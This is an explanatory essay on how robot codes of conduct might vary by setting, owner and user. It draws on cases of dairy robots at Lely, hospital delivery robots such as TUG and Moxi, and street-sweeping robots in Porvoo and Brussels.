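# Robot codes of conduct that vary with the setting, the owner and the user

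## What a robot code of conduct is and who has a say in it

A robot code of conduct is a set of rules for how a robot behaves towards people. The rules cover, for example, how close the robot comes to a person, how it asks someone to move, whose requests it carries out, and when it must stop. Engineers build the rules into the robot as software limits, default settings, lights, sounds and phrases. Robots now work in hospitals, streets, homes and barns, and one set of rules may not suit all of these places and everybody in them.

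A robot code of conduct sets out how a particular robot should treat people in a particular setting. It differs from a code of ethics for the people who build robots, such as the one Riek and Howard drafted in *A Code of Ethics for the Human-Robot Interaction Profession* (2014) for researchers, designers, engineers, product managers and marketers. Its overriding rule is respect for human persons, and fifteen principles follow, among them privacy, an obvious way to switch the robot off, and a record from which a court could reconstruct the robot's decisions. Only people can breach this code, though Riek and Howard also expect a robot to treat people at least as respectfully as a human would in its place, so far as that is feasible. Someone still has to work out what such respect requires of each robot where it is used, and write that into the robot's code of conduct.

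In *Robot Code of Conduct*, a 2022 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), Gonzalez Gonzalez observed that standards such as ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that work beside people, cover physical safety and little else. Such a standard can limit how hard a moving arm may press against someone, but it does not cover whether the robot should apologise afterwards or whom it may interrupt to ask for help.

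### Maker, owner, user and bystander

Take two robots, one that carries medicines and linen through a hospital and one that sweeps pavements. Each has a *maker*, the company that designs the robot and ships it with default rules. Each also has an *owner*, the person or organisation that buys or deploys the robot and controls its configuration. The hospital owns the first robot, and the city or its cleaning contractor owns the second. (EU law often calls this party the "deployer".)

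A *user* is a person the robot serves or takes requests from, whether or not they own it. The nurses who send for medicines are users of the hospital robot. The sweeper has hardly any users, perhaps only the worker who starts it in the morning. A *bystander* is a person who meets the robot without choosing to use it. Bystanders could include a visitor waiting for the hospital lift, a patient on a trolley in the corridor, and nearly everyone who meets a robot on the pavement.

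A robot's *setting* is the place, the task and the social situation together. The two settings here, a hospital and a city's pavements, differ socially as well as physically. Hospital managers know roughly who is in the building and can train the staff, but city officials can't know who is on the pavements or train them.

One person can hold several of these roles. A farmer who buys a milking robot and works beside it is both owner and user. Some users, however, have not really consented to dealing with a robot. Riek and Howard point out that a nursing-home patient, or the patient's guardian, can reasonably give consent, but a shop customer who can get service only from a robotic sales agent has no real way to refuse. They conclude that when people cannot refuse, the burden of managing the risk shifts to those who design and sell the machine. The argument for shifting it seems even stronger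 for the pedestrian, who did not want a service at all.

### From one universal code to duties on people

The best-known robot code is the set of three laws that Isaac Asimov gave to the robots in his science fiction stories of the 1940s. The laws are in order of priority. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two.

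Asimov's three laws are a single code for all robots, and they take no account of who owns the machine. Under the second law, an order from any human counts the same. Read literally, the law means that a passer-by could send a street-sweeping robot home, and a hospital visitor could redirect a robot delivering linen.

Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, raised other objections to Asimov's laws. No robot can know all the ways a person might come to harm, or understand every order, when people themselves get confused about what instructions mean. Asimov's own plots show that robots and people can find loopholes in the laws. Their main objection was that the laws are addressed to robots. In their view, robots are tools, and any law must bind the humans who design and use them.

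In 1996, the Japanese roboticist Shigeo Hirose proposed a code with a single rule, that robots must act morally. He argued that a robot achieves its mission most effectively when it aims at the best result for a whole system that includes other robots and human beings. A hospital robot that forces its way along a corridor may deliver its own load sooner but slow down everyone else, so by this measure it has done its job badly. Hirose thought of morality as a kind of engineering whose constraints and target functions a designer could modify to suit robots. This allows conduct to vary with the task, which Asimov's laws do not. But the result depends on whose interests are counted and how much weight each gets, and a hospital and its patients could easily disagree about that.

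The UK principles came out of a meeting in September 2010, at which two British research councils brought together people from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences. The group published five rules online in 2011 and in a journal in 2017:

- Nobody should design robots as weapons, except for national security.
- Humans, not robots, are the responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including privacy law.
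- Robots are products, and their designers should make them safe and secure.
- Designers should not use the illusion of emotion or intent to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent.
- It should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot.

For the last of these, the group compared cars with pets. In the UK a public agency keeps a register of who is responsible for each car, but nobody has to register as the owner of a cat. Boden and colleagues preferred the car model for robots, perhaps only for those that roam outdoors or work in public institutions such as schools and hospitals. A register would help an injured bystander begin to find out who was responsible. It would not make the owner liable for everything, since a designer and a user might share the fault if a design problem and the user's modification together caused the harm. Owners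 would also have duties towards users. For instance, a parent who buys a robot for a child has to supervise the child's use of it.

The group meant the rules to inform debate, not to serve as law, although BS 8611, the British guide to the ethical design of robots, incorporated them in 2016. Placing the duties on people seems right and fixes the oddest feature of Asimov's scheme, but it does not settle how any robot should behave. In one of the group's examples, a care robot watches a vulnerable person around the clock and sends the data to a hospital. This may help the patient medically but may also violate their privacy, and the group leaves designers to find the balance. Similarly, an engineer who knows that the hospital is responsible for a delivery robot still does not know whether the robot should wait behind a slow patient or ask to pass.

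### A code for dairy robots

Lely, a Dutch company that makes robots for dairy farms, has a code this detailed. Its machines milk cows, clear manure, distribute feed and push the feed back within the cows' reach. The machines had reached the market at different times and used different signals. Cila, González and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging HRI Theory and Practice*, report that the feed pusher showed an orange light when moving, the feed distributor used white and red lights, and the manure cleaner had no lights. Farmers generally bought several of these robots together and had to learn each one separately.

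Gonzalez Gonzalez wrote Lely's *Robot Code of Conduct*, a booklet for the company's own developers, as her master's project between September 2021 and February 2022. Lely employed her for the duration of the project, and she worked with two academic researchers and the head of the company's user-experience section. The booklet starts with five qualities that every Lely robot should show (accuracy, reliability, efficiency, clarity and friendliness) and illustrates them with thirteen short stories in the voice of a robot. It then gives worksheets with twenty questions about the goal, the user and the context of an interaction. The last part is a guide to lights, sounds and buttons. Red stands for something urgent, orange for attention, green for a good state and blue for information. Two seconds before a robot moves, lamps on its sides show where it will go.

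Much of the booklet is about manners. A robot that has entered someone's personal space should back up a little or apologise. It should give a farmer solutions and a technician explanations. Lely also counts cows and other robots as "users", which is broader than the usual sense. When a cow blocks the way, the robot should ideally check the data on her condition before choosing between a careful push and a message to the farmer. Politeness should suit the person and the culture, perhaps even the individual farm. It matters less in an emergency, so a robot should not send a long, courteous message when a barn is on fire. In some urgent cases, the booklet even allows a robot to bump into a person to get attention. A hospital would probably reject that rule for a robot that moves among frail patients.

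Farmers had a small say in this code. Cila and colleagues count interviews with 55 Lely employees, six outside roboticists and four farmers. Gonzalez Gonzalez reports that two farmers spoke to her during the early research and two more tried out sample stories near the end. At a workshop, nine employees chose the code's qualities from twenty values drawn from company documents such as the brand book and the employee handbook. At a second workshop, nine engineers discussed how to put those qualities into practice. Gonzalez Gonzalez says the stakeholders she consulted did not take part in designing the code, though the contact was close enough that the process felt to her like co-creation. A committee of two Lely employees looks after the booklet, which includes an invitation for colleagues, not customers, to send the committee suggestions.

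The project was meant to help developers, and the booklet tells them to involve users whenever they design a new signal. Still, the maker decided what good conduct was, partly with its own image in mind, since the booklet describes the robots as ambassadors of the brand.

Twenty-seven employees evaluated the code, and by 2024 Lely was using it in the requirements for new projects and had created the job of robot interaction designer. This is good evidence that the code was adopted, but there is little evidence that it improved experiences in the barn. Gonzalez Gonzalez wrote that a more precise validation would need further tests, and Cila and colleagues also noted that Lely may still need to test systematically what the guidelines achieve.

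### Minimum rules and adjustable rules

Owners can change a robot's conduct whether or not the maker has planned for it. Cila and colleagues learned of farmers who switched off a safety sensor on an automated feed kitchen because they thought they could predict its movements. Three years after the Lely code, in another Delft thesis written at the company, *A New Robot Sound Vocabulary*, de Jong (2025) found that some farmers had removed the warning buzzer from their robots. The farmers she interviewed could not tell what the sounds meant or which robot was making them, found them unpleasant, and worried about disturbing the neighbours. But removing the buzzer put everyone in the barn at risk, and a visiting vet or a child may need the warning even if a farmer who knows the machines well does not.

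Cases like this call for a distinction between *minimum rules*, which neither the owner nor the user may switch off, and *adjustable rules*, which either may set to suit the place or the person. For a hospital robot, stopping when somebody steps in front of it is an obvious candidate for a minimum rule, while the choice between a spoken message and a light at night could well be adjustable.

A minimum rule can fix one part of a behaviour and leave the rest open. It might require a moving robot to give a warning that people nearby can notice, but allow a range of pitches and volumes. De Jong's remedy fits this pattern, since she kept the warnings but gave each robot a distinct voice and proposed ways to make the sounds rarer and quieter without losing their safety function. A minimum rule that people find intolerable will not last long in a barn where the owner can alter the robot.

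Some minimum rules restrain the owner to protect strangers. Boden and colleagues considered whether an owner might protect a robot from thieves and vandals with a built-in taser, and decided that a robot should never be armed to defend itself. They knew that this went further than existing law, under which the general question would be whether the owner had committed a crime such as assault without reasonable excuse. An owner might well want the taser, and the people it would hit have no say in how the robot is configured.

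Gonzalez Gonzalez also proposed separating the binding parts of the Lely code from its recommendations. Developers would have to check each new design against the practical guide before release, while the five qualities would serve as inspiration. However, the binding parts would apply to Lely's staff, not to the robot's owner. Even if every developer at Lely had to include a light signal, a farmer could still cover it with tape. A minimum rule in the sense used here must also bind the owner.

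The disagreements about robot conduct come down to three questions, and the dairy barn already gives a partial answer to each.

- **Should norms vary with the setting?** Gonzalez Gonzalez came to think that guidelines must either be very broad or fit one application, and a session with roboticists from outside Lely strengthened that view. Even within one company, staff who agreed that a robot should be honest doubted that honesty meant the same thing when it reports its state as when it explains a fault.
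- **Should norms vary with the user?** Two farmers who lived ten minutes apart wanted different things from their robots. On the other side, a robot that shortens its signals for an experienced farmer may become unreadable to a newcomer, and the Lely worksheets warn developers about this.
- **Who may change the norms?** At Lely the maker wrote them and some owners altered them by hand, without asking anyone else who used the barn. Other arrangements exist, from rules that engineers write together with the people affected to laws that take certain choices away from owners altogether.

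## Hospital delivery robots on different wards

The wards of a single hospital are a good test of whether a robot's norms should vary with the setting, because the patients and the work differ from ward to ward while the owner, the building and the robot stay the same.

### One robot on two kinds of ward

Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) made an early comparison of this kind in *Robots in organizations*. They used ethnography, studying people where they work, at a hospital with an autonomous delivery robot. They compared the medical units with the post-partum units, where mothers recover after giving birth.

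Post-partum staff fitted the robot into their work and social life. On the medical units, the robot disrupted work and staff resisted it. Mutlu and Forlizzi attributed this difference to the patients, whose needs shaped each unit's workflow, goals, social relations and use of space. Medical staff had little tolerance for interruptions and felt that the robot's benefits didn't justify the burden it placed on them. It also kept breaking down in busy, cluttered corridors.

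A press account of the study, reproduced in the blog post *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, describes how hospital staff reacted to the robot. It was a TUG, a box-shaped machine made by Aethon that carried drugs between wards, took the lifts by itself and announced its arrivals aloud. One worker on the post-natal ward called it "my buddy". On the oncology ward, a nurse who was on the phone threatened to kick it in the camera if it said "TUG has arrived" once more, and some staff did kick it. Another worker complained of standing aside for patients while the robot "just barrels right on". In Mutlu's view, the robot had the same manners everywhere, which suited a relaxed ward but came across as demanding on a busier, more stressful one.

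The robot also had more help on the post-natal ward. Boinot's short summary of the study, *A robot as a co-worker?*, notes that staff there had fewer critical situations and multitasked less, and that a maintenance worker was always on hand to load the linen.

So the robot's conduct caused only part of the trouble. A quieter announcement, or a rule about giving way, might have dealt with the interruptions and the rudeness, but it would not have cleared the corridors or made the deliveries more useful to the nurses. Since the robot behaved the same way on every ward, it is also unclear how much improving its manners would have helped. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist* (2010), Aethon was using the findings to improve the robot.

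### Hospital robots in 2025 and 2026

Delivery robots have since become a regular product. In Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*, Diligent Robotics said it had placed nearly 100 of its one-armed Moxi robots in more than 25 American hospital systems since 2019. Other makers sell robots that connect to a hospital's lifts and locked doors. Relay Robotics' *BayCare Expands Autonomous Hospital Delivery with New Relay Robots* (2026) describes staff swiping a badge to load a locked bin, which the robot then takes to the laboratory or ward on its own.

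Robots now also serve oncology units, the kind of ward where TUG had its worst reception. At Sheba Medical Center in Israel, they carry chemotherapy from the pharmacy. The supplier claims in *deliverz.ai Introduces End-to-End Hospital Logistics Automation Platform in the U.S* (2026) that delivery time fell from 40 minutes to 14. If that is right, nurses there have a clear reason to tolerate the robots, although delivery time doesn't measure how the robots behave once they arrive.

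PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* reports that makers increasingly rent robots to hospitals. NEURA Robotics charges a fixed monthly fee to lease a robot that moves empty beds. A hospital that rents a robot is still its owner in the sense used here, but it may have to ask the maker before changing a setting.

Most of the favourable figures come from the people running the projects. In Moscow, six robots in two hospitals made over 4,500 deliveries in three months and saved nearly 3,000 working hours, according to city officials quoted in RTVI's *Роботы-доставщики пришли на помощь персоналу московских больниц*. That is nearly 40 minutes saved per delivery, which seems high. Such numbers call for caution because, as *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) points out, an automated trip does not necessarily give a nurse a continuous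 stretch of time for patients. The paper also warns that results from one hospital carry over to another only if the workflow and resources are comparable.

A deployment can still go badly, as it did at MultiCare, a system of 13 hospitals in Washington state. At the peak of its trial, MultiCare had 14 Moxi robots in five hospitals. Nurses told Proof News that the robot got lost in corridors and between floors, so they would not trust it with blood samples. One hospital dropped it in July 2024 and another in August 2025, when managers wrote that staff had not used the robots much. Diligent's chief executive replied that the early deployments had helped the company improve how Moxi handles lifts. Proof News asked 14 hospitals that had deployed Moxi whether they still used it. Five said yes and the others did not answer, so the rate of success is unknown.

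Most of these complaints were about navigation, which a code of conduct can't fix, but some were about conduct and were much like those of 2008. In *Saying goodbye to Moxi, the AI-powered robot*, an article in the nurses' union newsletter, Nodell (2026) reports that members found the robots annoying and often in the way, and complains that nurses had no say in the decision to bring them in. When the robot arrived, the union had not opposed it in principle but had asked for nurses to take part in such decisions (Washington State Nurses Association, *Tacoma General’s newest employee works 22 hours a day*).

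Wards differ a great deal. *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* (2026) is based on 53 hours of observing nurses, over 16 sessions, in a large teaching hospital in New England. The sessions covered the emergency department, intensive care, the area for patients before and after surgery, and a general ward. The researchers listed 78 barriers to robots and similar technology, including inconsistent layouts, policies and unit cultures. One unit was a single long corridor, another was U-shaped, and a third spread over two floors. The researchers concluded that robots currently suit background and auxiliary work best.

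### What a ward might set for itself

Five kinds of behaviour come up repeatedly in these accounts. Each has a part that a ward could reasonably adjust and a part that should be a minimum rule for the whole hospital. The division proposed below applies a rule to the whole hospital wherever a wrong guess could hurt somebody or people from several wards share the space.

| Behaviour | A ward could choose | The same on every ward |
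|---|---|---|
| Speech | A spoken phrase, a soft tone, a light or a message to a handset | The warning that the robot is about to move |
| Interrupting staff | Whom to alert, and when routine deliveries should wait | An urgent delivery always alerts somebody |
| Right of way | Whether the robot asks to pass or waits behind slow traffic | It stops for people and gives way to emergencies |
| Waiting | Where it parks, and how long it waits before leaving | It never blocks a door, a bed or the way out of a lift |
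| Entering rooms | Whether it may enter, or must stop at the door | It never enters without permission |

Speech is the easiest behavior to adjust. At Deaconess, another MultiCare hospital, Moxi made cartoonish noises and told staff "I'm here to pick something up", according to the American Hospital Association's *Telling the Hospital Story*. That may be charming on a calm ward, but it would be another distraction on the units the New England observers described. There, bed alarms, monitors and telephones compete for attention, staff struggle to tell the alarms apart, and the loudest sound is not always the most urgent.

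The right policy on interruptions depends on how many a ward already has. *Nurses' Work Interruptions and Responses* cites earlier research that put the range at 0.4 to 13.9 an hour. A robot that speaks up once an hour would more than triple the lowest rate, and at the highest it would add to an already heavy load. But some interruptions are necessary, and if a ward mutes its robot completely, an urgent drug could be left waiting in the corridor. A ward could instead vary how the robot and staff communicate, but still require the recipient to confirm. In the trials described in *Nurses’ Evaluation of a Service Robot for Inpatient Care*, the robot signalled its arrival and the recipient confirmed by voice or on a touchscreen.

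Right of way is harder to settle, as a Danish hospital found after installing robots in its basement in 2016 to pull heavy carts for the kitchen staff. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup (2021), in *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals*, observed two of the robots in May 2020 and interviewed 26 employees, 16 of them from the kitchen. The narrow corridors had one lane for pedestrians and cyclists and another for the porters' trucks, and nobody had formally assigned the robots to either. The hospital painted robot lanes at the junctions, but the robots left them to get around people and boxes, and stopped whenever something came too close.

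The porters did not benefit from the robots and could not easily overtake them. Some turned them off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them. Eight of the 16 kitchen staff went back to doing tasks meant for the robots. Robots that followed the minimum rule of stopping for people ended up blocking those people's way. A hospital therefore also needs a rule for what a robot does after it stops, such as backing into a side space or calling for help after a set time.

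The table's rule about lifts comes from a similar case. A nurse at Tacoma General told Proof News that Moxi had followed a colleague into a lift and wedged her into a corner, so she had to ride to the robot's floor before she could get out. Individual wards shouldn't set the rule for the lift, because none of them owns it.

Deaconess kept Moxi out of patients' rooms, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Deaconess rolls out nurse robots amid staff shortages*. A rehabilitation ward might prefer a robot that brings drinks to the bedside, while a ward with infectious patients probably would not. People interviewed for *Towards Considerate Human-Robot Coexistence* (2026) wanted robots to keep within clear professional boundaries, and one suggested telling patients about the robot in advance. Permission to enter a room covers only the delivery. What a robot should do when a patient refuses treatment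 is a separate problem, which is more acute with care robots in the home.

### The argument from setting

The case for letting wards choose rests on a more general argument:

1. People expect different conduct in different places.
2. A robot that ignores those expectations does its job worse or causes harm.
3. So the rules for a robot's conduct should vary with the setting.

Experiments support the claim about expectations. *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* (Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil, 2015) proposed that context activates particular norms in people's minds, and that robots need a similar capacity. *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, including Malle and Austerweil, 2017) then reported two experiments with participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for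 small paid tasks.

In one experiment, 100 people each looked at four photographs from a set of eight everyday scenes, including a library, a restaurant and a jogging path. They had 60 seconds per picture to type what one is allowed to do there. Separate groups listed what one is forbidden or supposed to do, but the detailed results concern permissions. Participants agreed strongly on the main items, with 84% mentioning reading for the library and 87% mentioning running for the jogging path. The lists for different scenes hardly overlapped. Of the 56 actions in the eight top-seven lists, only five appeared under more than one scene.

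The other experiment tested whether people would reject actions from other scenes. Each of 360 participants saw four of the pictures, with 14 actions for each. Seven were top answers for that scene, and seven were top answers for other scenes but physically possible in this one. People judging permissions accepted 97.2% of the scene's own actions and 66.1% of those from other scenes. In the library, they accepted only 43% of the actions from other scenes.

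This is good evidence that people's norms depend on the place. It also shows that many norms carry over, since people accepted about two-thirds of the borrowed actions. That fits a code with a common core and some local settings. But the participants judged human conduct, and a library differs from a jogging path much more than one ward from another. The reactions to TUG are more direct evidence about robots on wards, though they come from a single hospital.

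Ignoring expectations clearly made robots less useful, since annoyed staff kicked them, sabotaged them or stopped using them. The evidence that it harmed patients is much weaker. Nurses at MultiCare worried that a late blood sample would delay critical care, so they didn't send blood with the robot, but their worry stemmed from its poor navigation.

Even if both claims are true, the conclusion needs some help. A hospital could have one rule for every ward, such as "do not interrupt a busy person with a routine delivery", and still get different conduct on each. The notation that Sarathy and colleagues use makes this easy to see. They write a norm as a conditional,

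*C*₁, …, *C*ₙ ⇒ *D*(*A*),

where the *C*s are conditions of the context, *A* is an action or a state, and *D* marks it as obligatory, forbidden or permitted. A single code can therefore contain "on the oncology ward, if the nurse is on the phone, announcing a routine delivery aloud is forbidden". Each norm also carries an interval between 0 and 1 that expresses how well the evidence supports it. In their library example, the ban on yelling gets 0.9 to 1, while the ban on talking gets only 0.3 to 0.6, because the evidence is mixed.

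TUG could not tell whether it was a good time to interrupt. The general rule might be enough for a robot that could reliably tell who was busy. For a robot without that ability, a setting for the whole ward is a crude substitute, but better than nothing. Even a more perceptive robot would need somebody to decide what counts as busy and which deliveries count as routine, and the answers could well differ between oncology and post-partum care.

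People's expectations may also conflict or be unfair. The Danish porters wanted a clear corridor and the kitchen staff wanted their carts moved, and no rule about right of way could fully satisfy both. Staff might also expect a robot to give way to doctors but not to cleaners. The rules for a ward can start from what people there expect, but somebody still has to judge whether those expectations are fair.

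### People who move between wards

Local rules may help a nurse who always works on one ward but confuse people who move between wards, such as porters, on-call doctors, relief nurses and transferred patients. A porter who has learned to listen for a robot's voice may step back into one on a ward where the robots are silent.

Some hospital equipment already looks compatible when it isn't. *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* describes an emergency department that had bought a new defibrillator whose cable fitted the department's other devices but did not work with them. The paper treats such mismatches as a safety concern. Two robots that look identical but follow different rules could mislead people in the same way.

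One reply is that following local norms makes a robot easier to predict. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, give predictability as one reason robots should conform to human norms. People lower their voices when they enter a quiet ward, and few of them would be surprised if a robot did the same. A single set of rules also does not guarantee predictability. The Danish robots had no separate modes for different corridors, and staff still could not tell where they would drive.

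This reply works for people who know the ward's habits, but much less well for a relief nurse on her first shift or a patient who arrived an hour ago. Limiting what can vary protects them better. If the warning before movement is the same everywhere, the porter can rely on it even where the robot no longer announces its deliveries. The hospital could also let wards choose only from two or three approved modes, and give each mode a coloured light or panel so that robots with different rules look different. Staff can learn these modes in training, which passers-by on a street don't receive.

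With those limits, the objection seems to be a reason to restrict local variation rather than forbid it. Before buying a fleet, a hospital should find out how many modes people can keep apart. It could let porters and relief nurses meet the robot in each mode and ask them what the robot will do next. The Danish hospital ran no pilot before it installed its robots, and Tornbjerg and Kanstrup think a pilot might have revealed the problems in time to fix them.

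## Street-cleaning robots and the passers-by who never agreed to them

Most people who meet a street-sweeping robot are bystanders who, unlike a hospital's porters and nurses, have no training. They also have no contract with the city's supplier, and the pavement the robot is sweeping may be their only way home.

### From DustBot to city fleets

DustBot, an early EU-funded project that ended in 2009, developed two kinds of robot. CORDIS, the EU's research information service, describes DustClean, a cleaning robot that also measured air pollution, and DustCart, a rubbish collector small enough for alleys that refuse lorries could not enter. Registered residents summoned DustCart by text message, according to Örebro University's *Dustbot*.

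In the summer of 2010, the small medieval Italian town of Peccioli used the DustCart robot to collect household rubbish as a real public service. Salvini, Teti and colleagues (2011), who took part in the test, report that 35 people used it over nearly eight weeks. The robot travelled among pedestrians, bicycles and cars without an accident, though the streets were too narrow for robots and cars together, even with a robot lane. The organisers held public meetings, trained residents to use the robot, and put up signs warning of its cameras. The test was too short to show whether people would obstruct or vandalise the robot. Still, Salvini and colleagues concluded that acceptance no longer depended only on the people who chose to use it.

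Some Chinese cities now run fleets of cleaning robots. In one subdistrict of Shenzhen, 36 machines clean 2.7 million square metres, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Sanitation robots give workers a break in Pingshan* (2025). Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Municipal Parks to Welcome 72 Robots and Smart Devices* lists sweeping among the tasks of robots in 14 parks. Europe's deployments are smaller. Lupa.cz's *Pražský Karlín bude mít nové autonomní roboty, mají zametat ulice* reports that a district of Prague has approved a 12-month trial. The Russian city of Samara is testing two models that weigh 400 and 570 kilograms and move at walking pace. Its mayor asked residents to treat the machines with care and not to damage them (*На улицы Самары в тестовом режиме запущены роботы-уборщики*).

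The published figures mostly cover the area cleaned, and little has been published about how people on the pavement got on with the machines. Porvoo, a Finnish city of about 52,000 people, has given more detail than most. According to the City of Porvoo's *Sweeping Robot* (2026), its robot began work in August 2026. Since October it has driven without an operator beside it, usually four nights a week, while staff at a remote centre monitor it. It sweeps at about 4 km/h and stops for people and vehicles. The city chose the quietest hours for sweeping, such as the break in bus traffic at the market square. Narrow spaces, high kerbs and e-scooters caused difficulties. The city calls the first season's experiences positive, but has not published a survey of the people who met the robot.

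Kurrant's *City of Porvoo Deploys Autonomous Electric Street Sweeper From Trombia Technologies* (2026) reports that Porvoo buys a sweeping service from Trombia, the machine's maker, under an eight-year contract that includes monitoring and maintenance. The city does not own the machine, which is roughly the size of a small car, but it plans the sweeping, and Trombia's staff program the routes. The city and the company therefore share the role of owner, and a resident with a complaint may not know which to approach.

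### What can stand in for consent

Porvoo asks people on the roadway to treat the robot like any other working machinery. On the pavement, it asks them to keep to the edge, and to take another route if there is no room to pass. Most people in a market square at night can easily make that detour, but it is a lot to ask of a wheelchair user if the other route has a high kerb.

Cities seem largely justified in using street-cleaning robots without asking every passer-by first. Nobody individually consents to a sweeper with a driver either, or to buses and scaffolding. Elected councils decide such things, and if every resident had to consent, one refusal could end street cleaning for everybody. But without a driver, a pedestrian can no longer catch somebody's eye or argue with them.

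Data protection law already allows some data collection without consent. Van der Schoor, El Miri and colleagues explain in *Responsible Service Robots* (2025) that, under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a city can justify a robot's cameras by the public interest. Another possible ground is a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the right to privacy. That balance depends partly on whether people would reasonably expect the processing and how it is likely to affect them. Van der Schoor and colleagues think a robot that uses cameras to empty litter bins would probably pass this test. People must still be able to find out about the data collection and access the data.

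Reasonable expectation is a useful test for the robot's conduct too. Most people would expect a sweeper to use its sensors to avoid them. They might not expect it to inspect the neighbourhood, yet in Nanjing the sweepers also look for potholes and damaged public facilities, as Xinhua's *Robot cleans 7,000 m² in an hour* (2026) reports. Potholes are harmless enough, but a camera that can find them can also show who was sitting on a bench at two in the morning. A city should have to justify each additional use separately. (Robots that patrol on purpose raise this problem more sharply, as the San Francisco case will show.)

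A city can make up for some of the missing consent by sending the robot out when few people are about, making it give way to pedestrians, and providing a person to complain to. It could also give residents a say before it signs a contract.

### Who took part in the Brussels workshops

A project in Brussels called "Robots and the City" tried to involve people at this early stage. Van der Schoor and colleagues describe three workshops in October 2024 with 40 participants. In the first, participants listed problems in the city. They then discussed existing robots and rated whether each one tackled a relevant problem and was well suited to it. At the last workshop, they made cardboard prototypes.

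Participants listed problems such as sorting and collecting rubbish, protecting pedestrians, and maintaining roads and sewers more often. They wanted robots that addressed the underlying cause of a problem, were simple to use and benefited everyone. One group designed a robot that would clean, provide information and help people using public transport. Another proposed a translation assistant for municipal offices, and participants wanted its height to be adjustable so that people could use it at eye level.

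Participants found quick robot movements unpredictable and distrusted them. They saw no point in a robot imitating a person or an animal without a practical benefit, although they also said that human-like features could make a robot easier to relate to. They worried about jobs, surveillance and liability for injuries, and said they trusted products that need a compulsory licence. These reactions suggest that a street-cleaning robot should move slowly and steadily, have a plain shape and carry a visible sign of approval.

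Half of the participants (about 20 people) were civil servants, 35% (about 14) came from industry and 15% (about 6) from academia. All of them came from Brussels, so they presumably use its pavements, but the breakdown has no category for disability groups or people who attended simply as residents. It also doesn't show whether any street cleaners were there, though the participants talked a good deal about jobs. Van der Schoor and colleagues recommend including community groups and suggest citizen juries. They also name people who are too often left out, such as those who extract the raw materials and dispose of old machines.

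The absence of disability groups seems the most serious gap for a code of conduct. A civil servant can say which permit a robot needs, but probably not whether a blind pedestrian would hear it coming. The participants also became more interested in robotic solutions as they built their prototypes. This is encouraging for workshops as a method, but people who have spent a day building robots are a poor guide to how passers-by will react to one.

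Van der Schoor and colleagues noticed that some tasks on the list did not need a robot, and concluded that responsible robotics sometimes means not using one. No passer-by can make that choice alone, but participants in a workshop could recommend it before the city buys anything.

### One manner for everyone, or one for each person

People would not have agreed on how a robot should address them even if everybody had been consulted. In *What's appropriate?!*, Lena Fiedler, a researcher at the Berlin Ethics Lab of the Technical University Berlin, imagines a park where the same robot could meet joggers, cyclists, two elderly women on one bench, and teenagers drinking and playing loud music on another.

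The designers could give the robot one manner for everybody. It might always speak German, at a fixed volume, and call people "sir" or "madam". Fiedler objects that this imposes one group's norms and excludes others, even if the designers have consulted people. A robot that adapts to each person instead has to guess what they want from how they look. In her example, a robot speaks German to elderly women but assumes that a person of colour speaks English. She adds that even a widely accepted norm may be oppressive, so it isn't safe for the robot to just follow what most people expect.

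Fiedler also thinks that existing law is poorly suited to social robots. She writes that autonomous robots in traffic may use only certain acoustic devices, and only to give warnings, so a robot on the street may not legally say "hello" without a special permit. She does not name the provision, so this account of German law relies on her alone. A rule for robots in traffic also might not apply on a park path like the one in her example. In Stockholm, by contrast, a fleet of delivery robots uses sounds and lights to interact with people, though Pelikan, Rudmark and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Delivery Robots in Dense Urban Environments*, found no clear standards for designing either. If Fiedler is right about Germany, a sweeper there needs a code that works without speech.

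Fiedler proposes two remedies. The first adapts "Ethics by Design", Brey and Dainow's method for building six values into an artificial intelligence system from the start: human agency, privacy, fairness, well-being, transparency and accountability. She takes this to mean, among other things, that robots should not collect or analyse personal data to change how they treat somebody, but should still help people with their individual needs.

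A robot can meet both of those demands, despite their apparent conflict, if it responds to what people do or ask for and doesn't guess who they are. It can't meet a need it knows nothing about, but it could give anyone who is moving slowly more time, whatever their age, and let people choose a language by pressing a button. This is a way out of the dilemma that Fiedler's two flawed approaches leave open. It works better for a guide robot than for a sweeper, which may pass somebody in a few seconds. But a sweeper also needs to communicate much less, and can often just stop and show a light. Its warnings should use both light and sound so that deaf people and blind people can notice them.

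Fiedler's second remedy is "Robots for Social Justice", by Zhu and colleagues, which draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach. Its test is whether a robot helps people do and be more, for instance to be healthier or more playful. This is a good test to apply before deploying a sweeper, and it gives the city a reason to care about people who can't easily get around the machine. It does not settle how to weigh cleaner air for the whole square against a lost place to play. Somebody still has to decide that, and Fiedler points to work on the power roboticists hold.

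She admits that both remedies remain largely conceptual, and she encourages engineers to build surprising robots that defy social norms. That could be a good idea for a guide robot's voice or appearance, but a 570-kilogram sweeper should move predictably.

### Right of way on a narrow pavement

Places differ on who should give way when a robot meets a pedestrian, and most of the evidence comes from delivery robots. Axios (2021) reported that Pennsylvania had classified them as "pedestrians" and allowed them to weigh up to 550 pounds (about 250 kilograms) and travel at 12 miles an hour (about 19 km/h), and that much of the opposition came from pedestrian and accessibility advocates (*Sidewalk robots get legal rights as pedestrians*). Denmark limits self-propelled robots to 6 km/h, according to the Danish Technological Institute's *The Danish Traffic Act has changed*. Draft Russian rules described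 by Astera would let delivery robots drive at 10 km/h on pavements but require them to yield to pedestrians.

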